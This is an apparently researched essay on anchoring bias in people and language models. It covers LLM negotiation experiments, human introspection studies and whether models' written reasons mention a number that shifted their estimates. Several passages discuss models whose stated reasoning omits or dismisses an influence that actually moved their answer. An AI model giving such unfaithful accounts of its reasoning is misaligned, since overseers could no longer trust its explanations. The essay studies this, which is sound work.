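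One of the paper's examples suggests that this happened. GPT-4o, with a target of $2,550, was selling an apartment to another copy of GPT-4o, whose target was $1,530. The baseline seller asked for $2,550, then $2,300, then $2,150, while the anchoring seller asked for $2,750, then $2,650, then $2,450. In both negotiations, the buyer offered $1,530, then $1,900, and then accepted the seller's third price.

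The higher opening price therefore didn't raise the buyer's counteroffers. The final price rose by $300, more than the $200 increase in the opening price, because the seller made smaller concessions. The anchoring seller also suggested that it might include some utilities, so the buyer may have got more for its money, which the utility score ignores. This is only one product, but it shows that a higher final price doesn't by itself establish that the opening price anchored the buyer.

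To avoid too many failed negotiations, Takenami and colleagues also told buyers that they could accept a higher price if the item was really good or came with other benefits. This instruction makes the simulation a poor test of whether an ambitious offer is worthwhile, since the main drawback of such an offer between people is the risk of no deal.

They then replaced the buyer with a reasoning model, either o1 or QwQ, and kept the same seller. This table shows how far the buyer's utility fell from the baseline, so a smaller number means the seller's tactic had less effect.

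| Buyer | Not informed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but without a warning, this was true only of QwQ. o1 lost about as much to the seller's tactic as GPT-4o did. QwQ and Qwen2.5 are the better pair to compare because QwQ's developers built it from Qwen2.5, but the further training may have changed more than the length of its reasoning.

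The paper also examines 50 negotiations in which GPT-4o and o1 faced the same opening price and had been told about the tactic. o1 paid less in 35 of them. But o1 also paid less than GPT-4o in the baseline, so it may be better at bargaining in general rather than more resistant to the opening price.

The informed buyers did better, but their prompts combined a warning with advice to stay focused on their own target, make a low counteroffer if necessary, and ask the seller to justify a high price. The advice may have mattered more than the warning, since Galinsky and Mussweiler found that the first mover's advantage disappeared when people concentrated on their own target.

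After each deal, both models answered 16 questions about their satisfaction on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o buyers paid more in the anchoring condition, yet their average rating of the process rose slightly, from 5.30 to 5.42. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyers treated the seller's concessions as their own success. They compare this with people, whose satisfaction can also differ from their financial results. But Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious offers usually leave people less satisfied, so the GPT-4o buyers differ from people in this respect.

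### Haggling without misjudging the price

A final price can follow the opening offer simply because of how two sides haggle. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found a correlation of .716 between the initial and final prices when models played a buyer and a seller. The models also tended to propose prices close to the average of the two most recent offers.

An opening offer can change the final price without changing either side's view of what the item is worth. Suppose the buyer always answers the seller's opening price with $40, and each later proposal is exactly halfway between the previous two. If the seller opens at $60, the proposals run $60, $40, $50, $45, $47.50 and so on, settling near $46.67. If the seller opens at $90, they settle near $56.67. An extra $30 in the opening price adds $10 to the final price, which gives an anchoring index of 0.33, about the same as for many human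 estimates.

Splitting the difference may still be a bad strategy, since a seller who expects it can ask for more. But it is a different problem from misjudging an item's value, and would need a different remedy.

More recent studies of negotiating models also find that opening offers matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply contracts in which the buyer had private information. When the buyer opened, the correlation between the opening and final quantities was .911. This could easily arise without anchoring if buyers with different needs each asked for roughly what they needed and got it. When the seller opened, the link was weaker and depended on the type of buyer.

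The study's result for payment terms is harder to explain in this way. When buyers opened, the final payment terms stayed close to their opening proposals for every type of buyer. But the models chose their own proposals, so the result is still a correlation.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) comes closer to a proper control because it set the seller's initial price at either $550 or $520. In tests of GPT and Gemini models, the higher price generally led to higher deal prices, and deal prices were lower still when the buyer made the first offer. Because the opening price was fixed, tougher sellers couldn't choose higher ones. But the buyer could reasonably take $550 as evidence of what the seller would accept, and splitting the difference would produce the same pattern.

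A stricter experiment would use a scripted seller and tell the buyer the seller's reservation price and that the opening price was random. The seller's later concessions would follow the same schedule whatever the opening price was. Researchers could then compare the final price and the buyer's private estimate of the item's value after high and low openings.

### Whether negotiators credit the opening number

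Negotiators can hardly avoid mentioning the opening offer, so a mention is weak evidence that they recognise its influence. In the baseline apartment sale, the buyer thanked the seller for coming down from the original price. In the anchoring version, the buyer accepted $2,450 and gave the possible utilities and flexible lease as its reasons. It didn't say that the seller's first price had affected what it was willing to pay.

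We can't tell from that whether the buyer would have left the number out of an honest account, because a buyer has a tactical reason not to tell the seller that a high opening price worked. Researchers would have to ask the buyer separately or examine reasoning that the seller couldn't see.

Nobody seems to have measured whether people or models mention the opening offer when they explain the price they agreed to. None of the 16 satisfaction questions that Takenami and colleagues used asks about the opening price, and Petrowsky and colleagues examined the deal and the recipient's satisfaction, but not how the recipient explained the price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* analyses both anchoring and the content of the models' reasoning, but separately. Researchers could combine the two by checking whether buyers who are randomly given higher opening prices cite those prices as a reason for paying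 more, or just find more to like about the apartment.

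## Do people know that the number influenced them?

Most people do not seem to know, though the evidence is thinner and more mixed than popular accounts suggest. When psychologists ask people whether an irrelevant number affected their estimate, many say it did not, but in the main set of experiments their estimates had shifted anyway. People's answers are still somewhat informative, because those who report more influence also tend to give higher estimates after a high anchor. In one later experiment, only people who said the number had influenced them showed any anchoring.

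### What people say when asked

In the last four of their five studies, Wilson and colleagues asked anchored participants, after they had given an estimate, to rate how much writing down the number had affected their own answer and how much it had affected other people's. On the nine-point scale, 5 meant no effect, and higher ratings meant the number had raised the answer. All the anchors were high, so a rating above 5 was in the right direction.

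| Study | Marked "no effect" | Average rating for self | Average rating for others | Correlation between reported influence and estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (physicians, identification number) | 79% | 5.22 | 5.43 | .30 |
| 3 (cancer cases, copied numbers) | 86% | 5.15 | 5.74 | .21 |
| 4 (physicians, prize on this question) | 5 of 22 people in Study 4 as a whole | 5.18 | 5.63 | .31 in Study 4 as a whole, not significant |
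| 4 (physicians, prize on another question) | as above | 5.75 | 5.33 | as above |
| 5 (physicians, mostly with warnings) | not reported | 5.23 | 5.53 | .26 |

Participants in Studies 2 and 3 who admitted some influence reported only a little. In Study 2, 79% of participants chose 5 ("no effect") and the overall average was 5.22, so the rest must have averaged about 6, one step higher. The corresponding average in Study 3 was almost the same.

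High rates of denial do not by themselves show that people were wrong. Many participants in Study 2 had done very little with their identification number. Those who only counted its digits did not give significantly higher estimates than people with no number, so "no effect" was a fair answer for them. The question also asked about the effect of writing the number down. Some participants had also compared their identification number with the number of physicians, and they could believe that the comparison had affected their answer but the writing had not.

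### Checking the denials

Wilson and colleagues therefore looked at the estimates of the people who had marked "no effect". In Study 2, these people estimated 322 physicians on average, while people with no anchor estimated 221. In Study 5, the figures were 365 and 219. In Study 3, among people who had marked "no effect", those who had copied five pages of numbers expected 3,110 students to get cancer, while those who had copied one page expected 1,402. All three differences were statistically significant in tests that used logarithms of the estimates to limit the influence of a few very large guesses.

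This is stronger evidence than the denials alone, because the people who admitted some influence cannot have produced the deniers' shift. Some deniers must be wrong, though we can't know what any particular person would have answered without the number.

The test does not show that everyone who denied being influenced was wrong. In Study 2, their estimates averaged 101 physicians more than the control group's, but that gap could arise if a quarter of them each added about 400 and the rest were unaffected. The test also does not show that the denials were sincere. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have been aware of the effect, and people who suspect that an identification number swayed them may prefer not to say so.

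Selecting people who denied influence probably weakened this result, since people with high estimates were somewhat more willing to admit it. Study 3 has the advantage that everyone in both groups had denied any influence. In the other two studies, the control group inevitably included people who would have admitted influence if they had seen a number.

The answers in Study 5 need a different interpretation because most of its anchored participants had been warned about anchoring. A warned participant who marked "no effect" may have meant that the number influenced her at first but she corrected for it. But the participants who marked "no effect" still gave estimates well above the control group's, so any who meant this had not corrected enough.

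### Signs of partial awareness

In all four studies, people with higher estimates tended to report more influence from the number, although the correlation was not significant in the small Study 4. Some people may have partly noticed the influence as it happened, or they may have inferred it afterwards from their estimates. For example, someone who has just guessed 900 physicians and remembers copying out 1,930 may conclude that the number must have affected the guess. Wilson and colleagues raise this second possibility and say that the correlation cannot rule it out.

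Researchers could test the second explanation by showing outsiders each person's anchor and estimate and asking them to rate the anchor's influence. If the outsiders' ratings followed the estimates as closely as the participants' own ratings did, researchers would not need to assume that participants had any inside knowledge.

Chapman and Johnson summarise Wilson and colleagues' work by saying that the vast majority of participants reported no influence from the number. That fits Studies 2 and 3 but not Study 4, where only 5 of the 22 anchored participants said the number had no effect, too few for a useful test of their estimates. The summary may not fit Study 5 either. Wilson and colleagues don't give the share of participants who denied any influence there, but the group sizes implied by their statistical tests suggest it was roughly two in five.

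The procedure may explain the difference. In Studies 4 and 5, everyone given an anchor had compared it with the number of physicians. In Study 2, only one of the five anchored groups had done so, and in Study 3 nobody had compared the anchor with the quantity they would estimate. Making the comparison makes it easier to suspect that the number affected the estimate, and it also makes the effect larger and so easier to notice. Denial may therefore be most common when the anchor has the least influence. The prize and the warnings could also have made people more suspicious of their own answers.

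The deniers in Study 5 also seem to have moved less than other anchored people. Their estimates averaged 365, compared with the averages of 487 to 641 that Wilson and colleagues report for four of the warned groups. The control group averaged 219, so the deniers moved about a third to a half as far as those warned groups. Someone's denial was therefore a useful sign that their estimate had moved less, but a poor guide to whether it had moved at all.

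Another result from Study 4 suggests that reports of influence can change while the influence stays the same. Some participants could win a dinner for two by accurately estimating the number of physicians, and others by accurately answering a later question about varieties of rice. The physicians group rated themselves as less influenced than other people, while the rice group rated themselves as more influenced. Yet the prize did not detectably change the effect of the anchor. People who tried hard to be accurate may have assumed that they had succeeded. Only 22 people gave ratings, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

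### An experiment in which only the admitters moved

Few experiments since 2000 have asked anchored people whether the number influenced them. One that did, *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring* (Lewinson and Katz, 2020), produced the opposite result. Online participants read about Steve, a man with chronic leg pain after a car crash. Two groups then spun a virtual wheel numbered from 0 to 10, programmed to stop on 2 for one group and 8 for the other. They said whether Steve's usual pain was higher than, lower than or equal to that number, and then rated it from 0 to 10. A third group spun a wheel of letters, and a fourth did not spin a wheel. The analysis covered 385 people.

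The median rating was 8 after the high number, 6 after the low one and 7 in both control groups. Lewinson and Katz then asked people whether the wheel had influenced their rating, and why or why not. They found anchoring only among people who believed the wheel had influenced them. They had predicted that people would deny any influence but that their ratings would shift anyway.

People may have been more aware of the influence in this experiment. The number and the rating used the same short scale, and the analysis excluded participants who could not correctly recall the number. Some may have treated the wheel as a hint and followed it deliberately, which they could easily have reported.

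But the result could also arise if nobody had any insight into what influenced them, because a person whose rating matches the wheel has an obvious reason to suspect the wheel. After it stopped on 8, 39% of participants rated the pain at exactly 8, compared with 18% of those who spun a wheel of letters. In Study 2 of Wilson and colleagues, someone who had seen 1,930 and answered 322 had no such match to notice.

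Suppose, for example, that without the wheel 90 people would rate the pain at 6, 7 or 8 in equal numbers, for an average of 7. The wheel stops on 8 and moves ten people up from 6 and ten up from 7. Now 50 people answer 8, and the average is 7.3. If everyone who answered 8 says that the wheel influenced them, and the other 40 deny it, the deniers' average is 6.5. They appear to have resisted the anchor, but only because everyone the wheel moved is now in the other group. Thirty of the 50 people who said the wheel influenced them would also be wrong, since they would have answered 8 anyway.

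Lewinson and Katz's result shows that people can be influenced by an anchor and know it, but it does not refute Wilson and colleagues' result. It also shows that whether people notice the influence may depend on how easily they can see a resemblance between the number and their estimate.

Asking people for an estimate both before and after the anchor lets them compare the two, but the first answer may keep the second from shifting, leaving them no shift to notice. In Lewinson and Katz's study, the fourth group rated Steve's pain, spun a wheel that stopped on 8, and rated his pain again. The median was 7 both times, and the ratings did not change significantly.

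It might be better to ask people what they would have answered if they had never seen the number. Their replies would be in the same units as the estimates, such as physicians or pain points, so researchers could compare them directly with the estimates of people who had seen no number. Researchers cannot tell from an influence rating of 6 out of 9 whether a person has underestimated a shift of 100 physicians.

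### Other people's answers

People in Wilson and colleagues' studies usually thought that the number had influenced others more than themselves. This fits a wider pattern called the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others' judgments than in one's own. If "others" means the other participants, the average ratings for self and others cannot both be right. The average influence on the group is the average of the number's influence on each participant, so accurate ratings of self and others should average about the same.

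In Study 2, however, the gap was only about a fifth of a point, and the average rating for others was still less than half a point above "no effect". Most people thought that an identification number would hardly affect anybody, rather than that they were exceptions to a powerful bias. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people ordinarily believe unrelated numbers could not influence their own judgments, but also note that participants recognised some influence on others.

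In Study 5, people's ratings of how much anchoring influenced others depended on what the researchers had told them. The average was 4.92 when the warning wrongly said that large numbers lower estimates, and about 6 when a correct warning came late in the procedure. Ratings of how much anchoring influenced their own estimates did not differ reliably between the groups.

Participants who had just read a warning and tried to follow it may have taken "other people" to mean people who had no warning, and reasonably expected them to do worse. That would explain the gap in Study 5, but not in Studies 2 and 3, where nobody received a warning.

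### Reasons that leave the number out

Asking "Did this number influence you?" draws attention to the number. In 1987, Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents the more open question of what they had considered when valuing a house. The psychologist Scott Plous describes the study in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*.

The agents toured one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona, and had 20 minutes to look around. They received a ten-page packet with the usual information about the property, its neighbourhood and recent sales nearby. The packets differed only in the listing price, which was about 4% or 11 to 12% above or below the house's professional appraisal. For the house appraised at $135,000, the agents' average estimates were:

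| Listing price | Appraised value | Recommended selling price | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $117,745 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $127,836 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $128,530 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $130,981 | $123,818 |

The highest listing price was $30,000 above the lowest, and it raised the agents' estimates of appraised value by $14,550, an anchoring index of 0.49. Most of the increase came between the two lowest listing prices. When the agents were asked for their top three considerations, only one in ten mentioned the listing price.

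That share does not mean that nine agents in ten denied using the price, because an agent who named the condition of the house, its size and recent sales nearby might have put the listing price fourth. People retelling the study easily lose this distinction. HBS Working Knowledge says the agents denied that the price had entered their decisions and pointed to features of the house instead. *Lynda Moore shows how anchoring money bias can twist our assessment*, a personal finance column that draws on a popular book, reports that 81% of the agents and 63% of a group of amateurs said the price had no effect. The column also says there were two listing prices rather than four, so there is little reason to prefer its figures to the textbook's.

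The listing price was an informative anchor, so agents who left it out of their reasons were not failing to admit a mistake. Plous thinks some agents may have been reluctant to admit relying on someone else's price, but that many were probably unaware of its effect. Agents' job is to value the house independently, so they have a professional reason to talk about the roof and recent sales.

If selective accessibility is right, the listing price could also have influenced the agents' estimates by drawing their attention to features of the house that they then truthfully cited as their reasons.

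An open question and a direct question can give different results for the same person. Someone may leave a number out of her reasons but readily agree that it mattered when asked about it. She may also mention the number only to say that she ignored it. The rating-scale studies cannot show how often people bring up an anchor unprompted, and a list of three considerations cannot show how many people would deny its influence. Lewinson and Katz asked for explanations in people's own words, but only after asking about the wheel, so those explanations cannot show how many people would have mentioned it unprompted. A useful experiment would give people a random number, ask for their reasons and only then ask about the number.

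### Working out a cause afterwards

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson offered a general explanation for such reports in their 1977 article *Telling more than we can know*. Wilson later led the anchoring studies. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* summarises them as arguing that people have little or no direct access to their higher-order mental processes. People may know the result, such as an estimate, but can learn very little from introspection about how they reached it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people instead explain the result with a plausible theory about what would cause it.

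This explains much of the evidence on anchoring. A participant knows that she copied 1,930 and answered 322, but she has to infer whether the first number affected the second. An identification number is not a plausible cause of a belief about physicians, so she says it had no effect. She may rate its effect on other people only slightly higher, because it seems an implausible cause of their answers too. A participant whose estimate looks suspiciously high, or exactly matches the number on the wheel, may infer some influence. The estate agents already had a theory of how professionals value houses, and the listing price was not a prominent part of it.

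People can also explain choices they did not make. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes an experiment in which people chose between two jams, then tasted their choice again and explained it. Sometimes the researchers secretly gave them the jam they had rejected. People missed more than half of these switches and justified the rejected jam as if they had chosen it. Researchers call this choice blindness, and *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* uses it to study whether people recognise the arguments behind their own political choices. These experiments show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that people know why they made a choice, but they do not test whether people can detect the influence of a number.

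Other research suggests that Nisbett and Wilson's claim is too sweeping. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people chose between options with several attributes and then reported how much weight they had given each one. Average correlations between the reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from .57 to .86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also identified exactly which method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A sample of decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their weights.

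Anchoring differs from choosing by attributes, because people mean to consider the attributes. Someone who cares about price when renting a flat can report that from her intentions. Nobody decides to give an identification number weight when estimating the number of physicians, so there is no intention to report.

Yet people can sometimes report an influence that they know is unjustified. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices*, participants chose between colours using sources of known reliability, some of which were right only 50% of the time. The unreliable sources still biased their choices, and participants accurately reported more influence when more of these sources favoured their choice. They remained biased despite recognising the influence, possibly because resisting it would have taken effort and the bias did not significantly reduce their accuracy.

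A 50% source carries no more information than a wheel's output, so irrelevance alone cannot explain why anchored people so often deny being influenced. But the unreliable sources did recommend an answer. Participants could see which colour the sources favoured and whether they had chosen it themselves, much as Lewinson and Katz's participants could see whether their rating matched the wheel. Someone who sees the identification number 1,930 and estimates 322 has no such match to notice, because the number doesn't recommend an answer and the estimate doesn't resemble it.

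## Do language models' written reasons mention the anchor?

Some language models often remark that a stray number in the prompt is irrelevant, and others hardly ever do. Most of the published evidence comes from arithmetic problems on which the number had almost no effect, so it can't show whether models leave out a number that has changed their estimates. Models do often leave out other influences. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites work in which reasoning models usually didn't mention the hints that had changed their answers.

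### Five things a model can do with the number

Suppose a prompt says that a random-number generator produced 900, then asks how many lighthouses Norway has. The model answers 400, but would have answered 250 if the prompt hadn't mentioned 900. It also writes a rationale, which here means any reasons it gives before or after an estimate. The rationales in this table are invented.

| What the model does with the number | Invented rationale |
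|---|---|
| Omits it | "Norway has a very long coast with thousands of islands, so I estimate 400." |
| Restates it | "The generator produced 900. Norway has a very long coast, so I estimate 400." |
| Dismisses it | "The 900 is random and tells me nothing about lighthouses. Given the long coast, I estimate 400." |
| Uses it as a starting point | "900 seems too many, even for such a long coast, so I'll come down to 400." |
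| Names it as an influence | "I estimate 400, though I would probably have gone lower if I hadn't just seen 900." |

The anchor raised the estimate by 150 every time, but only the last rationale mentions this effect. A reader might also suspect it from the rationale that starts at 900 and adjusts downward, because that describes anchoring and adjustment, even if it isn't presented as a problem.

Dismissals are easy to misread. The 900 is random and has nothing to do with lighthouses, so it is not evidence, but it could still have moved the estimate. If the model had written "I ignored the 900", that would have been a false claim about how it reached its answer.

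A model's written reasons can also attribute an answer to the 900 when the model would have given the same answer without it. One rationale can do several of these things. For example, "The 900 is random, but it does seem too high, so I'll say 400" dismisses the number and then uses it as a starting point.

### A stray number in a sum

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed count of such remarks in *Beyond Accuracy*. They gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 500 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school arithmetic problems. Each model answered every problem as written and again with an added sentence containing a number close to the correct answer. In one problem, Ali has $21 and Leila gives him half of her $100, so he ends up with $71. The altered version adds that a sign nearby displayed the number 72. Other versions put the number on a sticker, a receipt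 or a house.

Both models were given a one-line instruction to work step by step, and they answered each prompt once, at the setting that makes their output least random. Sun and colleagues counted a model as susceptible on a problem if it got the original right and the altered version wrong. They counted it as acknowledging the number if one sentence of its reasoning contained both a word for the number's source, such as "sign" or "receipt", and a flag word, such as "irrelevant", "ignore" or "not needed". Another language model checked the reasoning against this rule.

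They ran the same test with two other additions: a pair of irrelevant story details and a wrong answer that a friend had supposedly suggested.

| Addition to the problem | Right to wrong, GPT-4o | Right to wrong, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, GPT-4o | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray number near the answer | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 58.8% |
| Irrelevant story details | 1.4% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 76.8% |
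| Wrong answer from a friend | 1.4% | 1.0% | 31.6% | 89.4% |

When the stray number was included, each model failed five problems that it had solved without it. GPT-4o acknowledged the number in none of its five failures, and Claude Sonnet 4 acknowledged it in one.

GPT-4o commented on the number much more often when a friend had proposed it as the answer. The scoring may explain part of the increase, because for these problems a response counted as a comment if the suggested answer appeared close to a word such as "incorrect" or "mistake". A model that checks a friend's answer and finds it wrong will naturally write such a word near it.

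### What the failures can and can't tell us

The study shows that two models can get nearly the same answers right and wrong while writing very different things about the number, so how much a model writes about an anchor is a poor guide to how much the anchor affects it. The study is much less informative about models that were affected.

Five failures are too few to estimate how often GPT-4o acknowledges the number. If it did so in 45% of all such failures, it would still have about a 5% chance of acknowledging it in none of five. The paper gives a 95% interval of 0% to 0% for this rate because its method resamples the observed failures, and none of the five acknowledged the number. Sun and colleagues warn that these small groups show at most the direction of a difference, and a difference of a single problem is weak evidence even of that.

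The number may not have caused all of the failures. Across all three additions, GPT-4o went from right to wrong in 1.3% of trials, but its accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, so it must have gone from wrong to right in about 1.1% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in about 0.7%. A sign with a number on it is unlikely to help a model do arithmetic, which suggests that almost any change to the wording changes a few answers, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

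A wrong answer also need not be closer to the anchor. If a model didn't halve Leila's $100, it would answer $121, which is much further from 72 than the correct answer, $71. If it treated the 72 as money and added it in, it would answer $143. The stray number would then have affected the answer, but through a misreading of the problem rather than anchoring. And because 72 is so close to the correct answer, a model that was fully anchored in the Ali problem would be wrong by only one dollar.

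More basically, these problems don't call for an estimate. The model can calculate the answer from the other numbers, just as it can recall a well-known fact, so an anchor has little opportunity to influence the answer. Nearly all of the acknowledgments therefore come from trials in which the number did no visible harm. Claude Sonnet 4 acknowledged the stray number in 294 trials and failed only one of them. The 58.8% mostly reflects how often the model correctly identified a number as irrelevant while solving the problem correctly.

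The percentages are also limited by the scoring rule, which was designed to detect dismissals of the number. A model that wrote "the sign made me think of 72" would score zero, as would one that merely repeated the sentence about the sign. GPT-4o's 3.8% therefore does not show that the other 96.2% of its rationales left the number out. In a check of 50 responses, the scoring model agreed with human labels on 49, but this shows only that it followed the rule reliably.

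Claude Sonnet 4 may also tend to comment on problems whether or not they contain added text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate remarks about the added text from general caution, and that doing so would require matching problems with nothing added. One useful measure would be how often each model calls some detail of an ordinary GSM8K problem irrelevant.

### A stricter definition of an unmentioned influence

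To say that a model left out an influence, researchers first have to show that there was one. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, build this into their definition of an "unverbalized bias", which has two parts:

1. Researchers write two versions of each prompt that differ in one feature, and the model makes a yes-or-no decision on both. The feature must flip significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other.
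2. Among the pairs in which the decision flipped, the model cites the feature as a justification in at most 30%.

The test for the first part, McNemar's test, ignores all the pairs in which the decision stayed the same. In its simplest form, it compares the flips in each direction:

test statistic = (flips in one direction − flips in the other)² / total flips

Arcuschin and colleagues studied decisions, but the definition is easy to adapt to numerical estimates. Researchers could ask whether each estimate was above a cutoff, such as the model's usual answer without an anchor. Suppose that switching from a low anchor to a high one moves 40 estimates from below the cutoff to above it and 10 from above to below. The test statistic is 30² / 50 = 18, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the model mentioned the anchor in 8 of those 50 pairs, or 16%, the anchor would count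 as an unmentioned influence.

This deals with the random flips in the arithmetic study, since noise should produce about as many in each direction. It also treats some rationales differently. Here is how the two rules would probably score each kind:

| What the model does with the number | Sun and colleagues: acknowledged? | Arcuschin and colleagues: cited? |
|---|---|---|
| Omits it | No | No |
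| Restates it | No | No |
| Dismisses it | Yes | Yes |
| Uses it as a starting point | Only with a flag word | Yes |
| Names it as an influence | Only with a flag word | Yes |

Both rules count a dismissal as a mention, which makes them awkward to apply to anchoring. Arcuschin and colleagues say that calling a feature "not a factor" counts as citing it. So a model could write "the 900 is random, so I'll ignore it" in every flipped pair, move towards 900 in most of them, and still not meet their definition. For someone who reads the reasoning to find out what shaped the answer, this may be worse than no mention, because it falsely assures them that the number had no effect.

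The 30% limit can also mislead when many flips are random. Suppose 600 estimates cross the cutoff towards the anchor and 400 cross it the other way. Noise should be roughly balanced, so the anchor probably accounts for about 200 of the 1,000 flips. A model that cited the anchor in exactly those 200 cases would have a citation rate of 20%, so the anchor would count as unmentioned even though the model had mentioned it every time it mattered. Running each prompt many times would reduce this problem, because researchers could compare average answers. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version once, which makes sense when the aim is to search through many possible biases using little compute.

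### What estimation studies have done with the reasons

Most studies of anchored estimates do not examine the models' stated reasons. The main prompt in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* asks for a value and a unit, so there is no rationale to examine. Jhang asks for the number on the last line, so models can give reasons above it, but analyses only the number. Kraishan measures how long reasoning models think before they choose an answer, but does not classify what they write.

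*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* collected data that could help answer this question. It showed models earlier marks that were random numbers between 0 and 3.99, but the prompt presented them as real evaluations. The study collected about 185,000 usable marks and asked for a short rationale with each, but it analyses only the marks. If the models followed the order given in the prompt, they wrote each mark before its rationale, so the rationale can't have influenced the mark. Sorting the rationales by whether they mention the earlier mark would be an easy first study, though it would test a number that looked informative.

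Huang and colleagues seem to have published the only estimation study that counts mentions of the anchor. They used a language model to search DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought for explicit mentions, and found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often on questions where it was not anchored than on those where it was. They suggest that other information in the reasoning dilutes the anchor's effect.

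That could be right, but the pattern has more ordinary explanations. A model that knows the answer has little reason to discuss the anchor, and its estimate won't move much either. Pooling the two kinds of question could also produce the pattern. Of the 25 questions on which DeepSeek-R1 was anchored, 19 used the standard two steps, in which the model compares the anchor with the answer before giving an estimate. Only 41 of the other 75 did. A model will presumably mention the anchor more often after making that comparison, so the anchored questions would contain more mentions even if mentioning the anchor had no connection with being moved by it.

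This result is also the opposite of the arithmetic study's, where nearly all the acknowledgments came with correct answers. The two results are compatible because Sun and colleagues counted only dismissals, while Huang and colleagues counted explicit mentions more broadly. Researchers need to separate the kinds of mention before they can say how often models mention the anchor.

### The missing experiment

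The research lacks a language-model version of the test that Wilson and colleagues ran on people who denied that the anchor had influenced them. To run it, researchers would give a model random high anchors, random low anchors and no anchor, collect many estimates with reasons, sort the reasons into the five kinds, and check whether the anchors had shifted the estimates within each kind.

Most importantly, the questions should be ones where the model knows something about the answer without being sure of it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* suggests using questions on which the model's knowledge varies in degree, but doesn't yet do so. Asking each question repeatedly without an anchor would help to exclude those on which the model's answer is fixed. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave practically the same number 30 times in a row in 78 of 108 cases before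 the study introduced its high and low hints.

The prompt should say that the number is random, as Jhang's does, but the main version should leave out the comparative question, because a model that has to say whether Norway has more or fewer than 900 lighthouses can't avoid mentioning the 900. Kraishan told the model to restate the number in one condition. Researchers should avoid this too, because they want to see whether the model mentions the number unprompted.

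A fourth condition could keep the sentence about the random-number generator but remove the number. If the model calls that sentence irrelevant just as often, it is reacting to an odd remark, and its dismissals have little to do with the anchor. A fifth condition could attribute the same number to a reliable source. Jhang subtracts the anchoring index for random numbers from the index for supposedly reliable ones to measure how much the label matters. Doing the same with rates of mention would show whether a model mentions a number more often when it has a good reason to use it.

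The model should write its reasons before the estimate in some runs and after it in others, because reasons written first can change the estimate. Reasons written afterwards are closer to the explanations people give when an experimenter asks for them. Experimenters should ask the model directly about the anchor's influence only at the end, as they should with people.

The people or models that classify the rationales should not see the final estimates. If they saw an estimate of 890 after an anchor of 900, they might read an ambiguous sentence as an admission that the anchor had influenced the estimate. They should label every way the model treats the anchor in its rationale, so "it's random, but it seems too high" would count as both dismissing the anchor and using it as a starting point. For the main analysis, they could give each rationale only its most revealing label.

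Researchers could then calculate the logarithmic anchoring index separately for each kind of rationale, using the average logarithm of the estimates in those runs. An index above zero for rationales that omit the number, or for those that dismiss it as irrelevant, would suggest that the number influenced the estimates anyway. If the estimates shifted only in runs whose rationales used the number as a starting point or named it as an influence, the written reasons would be a good guide to whether the number had affected the estimates.

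This would take many runs, but not an unusual number. Asking 50 questions 200 times in each of five conditions would take 50,000 runs per model, about a quarter of the 192,000 evaluations attempted across eight models in the study of judges. Each condition would have 10,000 runs. If a model dismissed the number in 3.8% of them, as GPT-4o did in the arithmetic problems, there would be 380 dismissals per condition. If it named the number as an influence once in a thousand runs, there would be only ten such cases, too few for a useful index.

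### Sorting can create the effect it is meant to detect

A model writes its rationale after it has seen the anchor, so sorting by rationale undoes some of the benefit of assigning anchors at random. Here is an invented case in which the anchor has no effect at all. Whatever number it sees, a model heads for 40, 50 or 60 equally often. The anchors are 30 and 70. The model has one habit: it remarks that the number is irrelevant whenever the number is far from the answer it is about to give. It therefore dismisses the 70 when it is heading for 40, and the 30 when it is heading for 60. Using plain averages to keep the sums simple:

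| Runs | Average after 30 | Average after 70 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Number omitted | 45 | 55 | 0.25 |
| Number dismissed | 60 | 40 | −0.50 |

The runs that omit the number now falsely appear anchored, and the runs that dismiss it falsely suggest that the model moved its answer away from it. If the model instead mentioned the number only when its answer was close to it, the runs that omitted the number would show an index of −0.25, which would hide a real anchoring effect of the same size in those runs.

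How much this can distort the result depends on how many runs the sorting removes. Removing a group of runs shifts the average by the group's share of all runs times the gap between its average and that of the remaining runs. The shift is only 4% of that gap if a model mentions the number in 4% of runs, but more than half the gap if it does so in 59%. The test would therefore be much more trustworthy for a model that mentions the number as rarely as GPT-4o seemed to than for one that mentions it as often as Claude Sonnet 4. In either case, researchers should first report the index for all runs, and say how often each kind of rationale appeared after high and low anchors.

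Confidence causes a related problem. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that anchors move models less when the models are more confident. A confident model may also write less about the number or dismiss it more readily. Runs that dismiss the number could then have a low index simply because they come from questions on which the model was confident. Comparing the kinds of rationale within each question would remove much of this difference, though a model's confidence can still vary between runs.

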